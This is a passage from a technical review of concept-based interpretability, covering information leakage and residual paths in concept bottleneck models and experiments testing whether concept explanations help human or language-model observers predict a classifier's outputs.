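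Concept values can also carry information beyond the concept itself, a problem called information leakage. Zebras and tigers both have stripes, so the true value is 1 for both. If a model gives zebras 0.95 and tigers 0.85, the class rule can separate them by a difference unrelated to whether stripes are present. An observer who looks at the animal and enters 1 then can't reproduce the model's output, although an observer with the exact values still can.

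In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace this to the training objective, which rewards a value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. They measured how much the values reduce uncertainty about other class-relevant properties of the image, beyond what the true concepts reveal. They also tried a remedy that pulls each value towards a fixed target, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strictest version of this remedy.

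| Dataset | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the class is the object's shape and the concepts are other properties, which are weak predictors of shape. The ordinary bottleneck still got almost every shape right, so nearly all of its success came from leaked information. On these datasets, the remedy removed both the leak and the accuracy that depended on it. On the three more realistic datasets, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points and removed only part of the leaked information.

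A low value on this measure can be misleading. With a weaker version of the remedy, the extra information on Shapes3D fell to 2.5% but accuracy stayed at 100%, so the model must still have had information about the shape. The measure does not capture that information because it covers only the colours of the floor and walls.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If that limit is about 25% for MPI3D, the ordinary bottleneck's leakage is around 75 percentage points.

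A low leakage score can also mean that the model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs. One of them, ECBM, scored 0.0017 for leaked information about the class, while an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

Leakage matters most when someone corrects a concept. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite the concept's value, which should improve the output. But the standard replacement value also erases any other information the old value carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase its error. Their remedy made corrections more effective on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, but made little difference on the animal dataset, where there was little leakage.

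### Paths around the bottleneck

Some models, such as Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid, let some information reach the output without passing through the named concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls these concept sidechannel models. The extra route, or residual, makes up for concepts missing from the list, but the output then also depends on unnamed numbers.

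The hybrid has the same concept weights as the model without the residual, so its class-level explanation is the same. But the residual must change the output for at least 9% of the CIFAR-10 images and 16% of the CIFAR-100 images to account for the gain in accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it mostly changes answers in which the bottleneck had low confidence, so an observer would at least know to be careful when that confidence is low.

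The residual also weakens edits to the model. In one test, every training picture of a table included a dog. The researchers set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Across ten such cases, accuracy on pictures without the misleading concept rose by 9.3 points for the plain bottleneck but only 5.8 for the hybrid, presumably because the hybrid's residual still contained information about that concept.

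Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) address this problem in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model learns how the residual varies with the concepts, so correcting a concept also updates the residual. They report that the model is more accurate than competing designs when concepts are missing, and that corrections remain effective. The residual's values are still unnamed, though, so an observer can't determine them by looking at the picture.

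*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose final activations are the sum of a part for known concepts, a part for unknown concepts and a residual. The researchers kept the residual, although without it the concepts would account for all of the activations by construction. When they left it out, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, where guessing would give 0.25.

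In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost never complete. He trained two bird classifiers with an incomplete list of 22 concepts. The first used only those concepts and was 47.6% accurate. The second also used 500 unnamed values and was 73.3% accurate. He also trained the second to give the right class when all 22 concepts had their true values, which kept it responsive to corrections.

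He adds that an incomplete list prevents even a strict model from fully explaining its predictions. That is true if an explanation has to show why the bird belongs to its species, but the 22 values are still enough to predict the strict model's output, because they determine it completely, even when it is wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two training runs of the strict model. By this measure, the two classifiers have nearly the same class-level explanation, but their accuracies differ so much that they must give different answers for at least a quarter of the birds.

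## Can an observer with a concept explanation predict the model's outputs?

An explanation can describe a model well and still be little help in predicting its next output, as with the two bird classifiers. Researchers test this by showing the explanation to an observer, either a person or another AI model, and counting how often the observer correctly predicts the explained model's output on new inputs. They call this accuracy simulatability. It measures only predictions of the output, not of the direction or size of the model's response to a concept.

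### Three phases and a baseline

A typical experiment begins with an introduction, in which the observer learns the task, such as sorting short biographies by profession, and may receive a class-level explanation. In the learning phase, the observer studies some inputs and the model's outputs, perhaps with an explanation of each output. In the prediction phase, the observer guesses the model's outputs for new inputs.

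The new inputs come without explanations because an input-level explanation often reveals the output. LIME, a popular method that approximates a model around one input with a weighted sum, also displays the predicted probability of each class. Anyone who reads "93% positive" can name the output without understanding the model. The concept scores in Schrouff and colleagues' zebra study may have helped participants in the same way.

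The experiment also needs a baseline group that sees the same examples but no explanations. Observers can often predict a model's output by noticing patterns in the examples or by doing the task themselves, since a good model is usually right. If observers with explanations predict 85% of the outputs and those without predict 83%, the explanations added two percentage points.

### Students, huskies and foxes

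In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first human tests that combined this baseline with separate inputs for learning and prediction. They also included equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so that participants could not succeed by always giving the correct answer. One of their models judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

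In the main test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In a second test, they saw an input, its output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of that input. In total, 32 students made 2,166 predictions.

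The five methods showed influential words, simple rules, similar examples or edits that would reverse the decision, or combined all of these. None gave class-level concept explanations. Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points. On reviews, the changes ranged from −2 to +4 points, and none was significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, the only significant gain was 10 points on edited inputs, from the method that shows a similar example.

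That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. But most estimates had a margin of error of 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four points. Students also had to remember what they learned from the examples, which some found difficult.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation higher, so the ratings were not a reliable substitute for testing. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly distinguishes how sensible an explanation seems from how much it helps someone with a task.

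*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that an earlier study found that highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about the picture. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, recruiting 1,150 people online to test methods that highlight important pixels. Participants studied pictures shown with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for new pictures. The explanations helped with two of the three classifiers.

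*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used the same design to test concept explanations. Its method needs no example pictures of a concept. It cuts up the images that the model assigns to a class and looks for a small set of directions, to serve as concepts, whose weighted sums reproduce the activations of the pieces. To measure a concept's importance, it randomly reduces the concepts' weights and records how much the output varies. People see the image pieces that best represent each concept.

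One group saw only these class-level concepts, and another also saw maps of where each concept appeared in the learning pictures. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over three sessions. ACE is an older method that also finds concepts automatically.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
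| CRAFT, class-level concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, with maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

The result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence so far that class-level concepts can help people predict single outputs. Participants improved by 23 points without seeing an explanation of any particular picture. The researchers chose this classifier to test whether people could discover a bias, so many of its answers probably follow one simple rule, which people can apply to new pictures once they know it.

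The fox classifier tested whether people could understand complicated failures. Participants who saw concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation, and no pixel-highlighting method beat that baseline either. If a model makes mistakes for many different reasons, a short list of concepts for each class may direct attention to features that don't determine the output for a particular image.

### Knowing what matters

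Concept explanations can also fail earlier, when people try to work out which properties the model uses. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, drew simple block animals of two invented species that differ mainly in the position of their legs. They trained a classifier on pictures in which colour and block shape were also related to the species. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

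People were right 81% of the time when they saw a plain grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's output, but only 32% of the time when they saw automatically discovered concepts. Guessing would give 50%. The concept explanations highlighted regions of the pictures, but an animal's colour, shape and legs all lie in the same region. The five concepts were also only weakly correlated with the classifier's output, so other concept explanations might do better. The sorted grid is still a demanding baseline, because it shows people only inputs and outputs.

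Sixt and colleagues could also change one attribute of the drawings at a time and measure its real effect on the logit. The last column shows the fraction of the variation in the logit's change explained by the change in the attribute.

| Attribute changed | Share of outputs that change | Consistency of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
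| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Colour has a fairly consistent effect on the logit, so it is correct to say that the classifier responds to colour. But changing the colour leaves the output the same in 93% of cases. A participant who correctly identified colour as relevant would therefore rarely need that knowledge to predict an output.

### Language models as observers

Experiments with people are too expensive for comparing many explanation methods on many models. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead of people, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The language model had to predict the answers of five text classifiers on four datasets: biographies to sort by profession, two collections of film reviews, and tweets to sort by emotion. The experiment covered 24,560 settings, including variations in explanation method, prompt and choice of texts.

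The concepts were directions in the last layer before the classifier's output. Poché and colleagues usually named a concept by listing the five words that activated it most. One concept from the biographies was named "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel". The prompt also used plus and minus signs to show how strongly each concept counted for or against a class.

How they calculated these signs matters for single predictions. For each text, they multiplied the amount of the concept by the slope of the output with respect to it. A concept's importance for a class was the largest of these products among the texts the classifier assigned to that class. A single biography can therefore make a concept look decisive for a profession, even if the concept barely affects the output for the other biographies.

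Each setting used 40 texts, 20 for learning and 20 for prediction, and the classifier was right on half of the 40. Poché and colleagues compared methods within the same setting and ranked them by how many other methods each one beat or tied with. The table shows the ranks with GPT-4o-mini as the observer.

| Source of the concepts | All settings | Biographies | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Tweets |
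|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single neurons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

NMF, which CRAFT also uses, represents activations as sums of concepts in amounts that are never negative. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds the activations from a few concepts at a time. PCA and SVD instead pack as much of the variation as possible into a few directions, which may be why their concepts are hard to interpret. Explanations from PCA and SVD were worse than no explanation. Two versions of Gemini, Google's language model, also ranked NMF first and PCA and SVD near the bottom.

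A method can come first in such a ranking by winning often but by small margins. The comparison with no explanation is more informative, and its result depended on whether the observer knew the class names. In half the prompt types, Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0" so that the observer could not just do the classification task itself.

| What the observer received | Gain with real class names | Gain with hidden class names |
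|---|---|---|
| Class-level explanation, no examples | No significant gain | Clear gain |
| Class-level explanation and examples | No significant gain | Clear gain |
| The same, plus explanations of the examples | No significant gain | Clear gain, but no larger than without them |

With real names, GPT-4o-mini predicted the classifiers' outputs about equally well with or without an explanation. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. They took the gain with hidden names as evidence that the explanations could help an observer forced to use them. They also found that methods with better scores on measures such as completeness tended to rank higher, which suggests that the ranking reflects something real about the concepts.

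### High scores without any explanation

In September 2026, a partly overlapping team repeated and extended the experiment in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), using six datasets and four newer observers (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B). Each score combined results from five samples of texts, so it rested on 100 predictions instead of 20. The methods ranked broadly as before, with SAE, ICA and a variant of NMF above no explanation and PCA and SVD near the bottom.

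Observers gained little from concept explanations compared with having no explanation. With real class names, the best method, SAE, generally added one to three percentage points for three of the four observers. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

| Observer | Class-level explanation, no examples | Class-level explanation and examples | The same, plus explanations of the examples |
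|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gain | Not significant | Gain |
| Phi-4 | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not significant | Loss | Loss |

Explanations that highlight important words gave a significant gain only with Qwen, and written justifications gave none with any observer. Llama did worse with nearly every kind of explanation. It was the weakest of the four observers, so it may have handled the longer prompts poorly.

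More surprisingly, observers without explanations scored above 0.7 on several datasets, although they knew only the task and the class names and had seen no examples of the classifier's answers.

The balance between right and wrong answers makes this result telling. An observer that gives the correct answer to every question scores only 0.5 in this test, because it matches all of the classifier's right answers and none of its wrong ones. If r and w are the shares of right and wrong answers that the observer matches, its score is

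0.5 × r + 0.5 × w

To score 0.7, an observer that predicts all of the classifier's correct answers (r = 1) must also predict 40% of its errors (w = 0.4). If it predicts only 90% of the correct answers (r = 0.9), it must predict half of the errors. An observer with no information about the classifier's behaviour therefore predicted at least 40% of its errors.

It presumably did so by making the same mistakes. Both models may label a surgeon's biography as a physician's if it mostly describes visits to patients. Balancing the test removes the credit for knowing the correct answer, but a model can still gain by misclassifying the same texts as the classifier. Without a measured baseline, a score of 0.7 could easily be mistaken for understanding of the classifier.

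On the IMDB film reviews, the observers again judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier, but with the opposite effect on their scores. Without examples, all four observers agreed with the true labels more than 90% of the time, whether or not they had a class-level explanation. They agreed with the classifier only about half of the time, as expected from the balance of the test.

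On a task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, the main SVD concept for "dentist" was a list of academic words that counted against the class, while the SAE concept was a list of words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" that counted in favour of it. But the average score was 0.712 with either method. Explicitly telling the observer to imitate another classifier, even where the observer disagreed with it, generally lowered the observer's score. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the observer's own judgement was less reliable.

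### An explanation that only names the classes

Hiding the class names was supposed to solve this problem, but an explanation can reveal them. If it links "Class 0" to "scalpel, operation, surgical", the observer can work out that Class 0 means "surgeon" and go back to classifying the texts itself. The score then rises even if the explanation contains nothing about how the classifier differs from any other competent one.

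To measure this effect, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation in which each concept is just the name of a class. When the class names are hidden, the explanation links Class 0 to the concept "surgeon". It would be the same for any classifier with those classes, so it is useless as an account of this one.

With real class names, this explanation scored 0.002 higher than no explanation, which was not a significant difference. With hidden names, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and beat every genuine method. It led SAE, the best of them, by 0.022. Since all methods faced the same settings, SAE's gain over no explanation was about 0.138 − 0.022 = 0.116. The genuine methods' gain with hidden names is therefore no larger than an observer could get from learning the names alone.

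The learning examples are a poor substitute for such a key because about half of them show the classifier making a mistake. An observer may, for example, see a surgeon's biography with the label for "physician". These mistakes make the hidden labels harder to work out from the examples, so an explanation that reveals the labels is more valuable.

The genuine explanations may still have done more than reveal the class names. SAE concepts might convey some real information about the classifier while revealing the names less clearly. But a score measured with hidden names does not separate the two contributions, so the gain in the ConSim experiments is weak evidence that concept explanations help an observer predict a particular model. Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve this problem, because synonyms and related words also reveal them.

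### Too little information, or too little attention?

The gains with real class names may be small because the explanations contain little information about single outputs beyond what the observer already knows, or because the observer ignores useful information when it is easier to classify the text directly. Poché and colleagues favour a version of the second possibility, in which the observer's predictions depend largely on its knowledge of the task. They acknowledge that their results do not show that observers ignore the explanations.

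The IMDB result does not show whether the observer ignored the explanation or read it carefully. An observer that ignored it would give the true label, but a careful one might too, because an explanation that links "wonderful" to positive reviews does not show which positive reviews the classifier will get wrong.

The experiments with people suggest that the content of the explanation matters. Participants used CRAFT's class-level concepts for huskies and wolves, so inattention is less likely to explain why they failed with foxes. But people and language models may differ in how readily they set aside their own judgement.

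For future tests, Poché and colleagues recommend using several observers, preferably more capable ones, and reporting the size of each gain along with its significance. They also recommend a baseline that reveals the class names, and new or difficult tasks that an observer cannot solve from what it already knows.

They also recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes than its correct answers. If 90% of the test texts are mistakes, an observer that always gives the true label scores only 0.1. But with two classes, an observer that notices this from the examples can always give the opposite of the true label and score 0.9. The approach is safer with several classes, where the observer must also predict which wrong answer the classifier gives.

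To separate the two readings, researchers could first check whether an observer uses explanations at all. They could build a classifier with an odd but simple rule, such as calling a restaurant review positive whenever the service is good, regardless of the food. The explanation, in the usual format, would show that service has a strong effect and food has none. Every test review would describe either excellent food with rude service or terrible food with friendly service. An observer that uses the explanation would then predict every output correctly, while one that judges the reviews by the food would get them all wrong.

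A second group of observers would receive a false explanation, with food and service swapped. If their answers reversed, the explanation must have caused the difference. The researchers would then give the same observers a genuine explanation of an ordinary classifier and compare their scores with the baseline.

| Classifier with the odd rule | Ordinary classifier | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
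| Observer follows the explanation | Clear gain | The explanation contains useful information |
| Observer follows the explanation | No gain | The explanation adds little to what the observer knows |
| Observer ignores the explanation | No gain | The test says little about the explanation |

The ordinary classifier should have a task of similar difficulty, since an observer might follow a one-line rule but give up on a list of twenty concepts. Training a small program to predict the outputs from the concept values and importance signs alone would also help. If the program succeeds where the observer fails, the values and signs contain the necessary information but the observer does not use it.

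### Stronger observers

The four observers in the September experiment had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so more capable models might make better use of explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) offers some evidence from a related test of whether a language model's explanation of its own behaviour helps an observer predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. The five observers ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

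Observers predicted no better with the explanations than with only the transcript of the model's original answer. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. Many of the confident, specific claims in these explanations about what would change the answer were wrong, and a strong observer that pays attention to a false explanation is at a disadvantage.

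These were free-form explanations of single answers, not class-level concepts, and results for such explanations vary. Poché and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, by Hong and Roth, in which a model's written reasoning helped observers predict its answers to altered inputs much more than lists of important words did. An explanation of one input can therefore help observers predict the output for a slightly different version of it, but a class-level explanation has to support predictions for inputs that may have little in common beyond their class.
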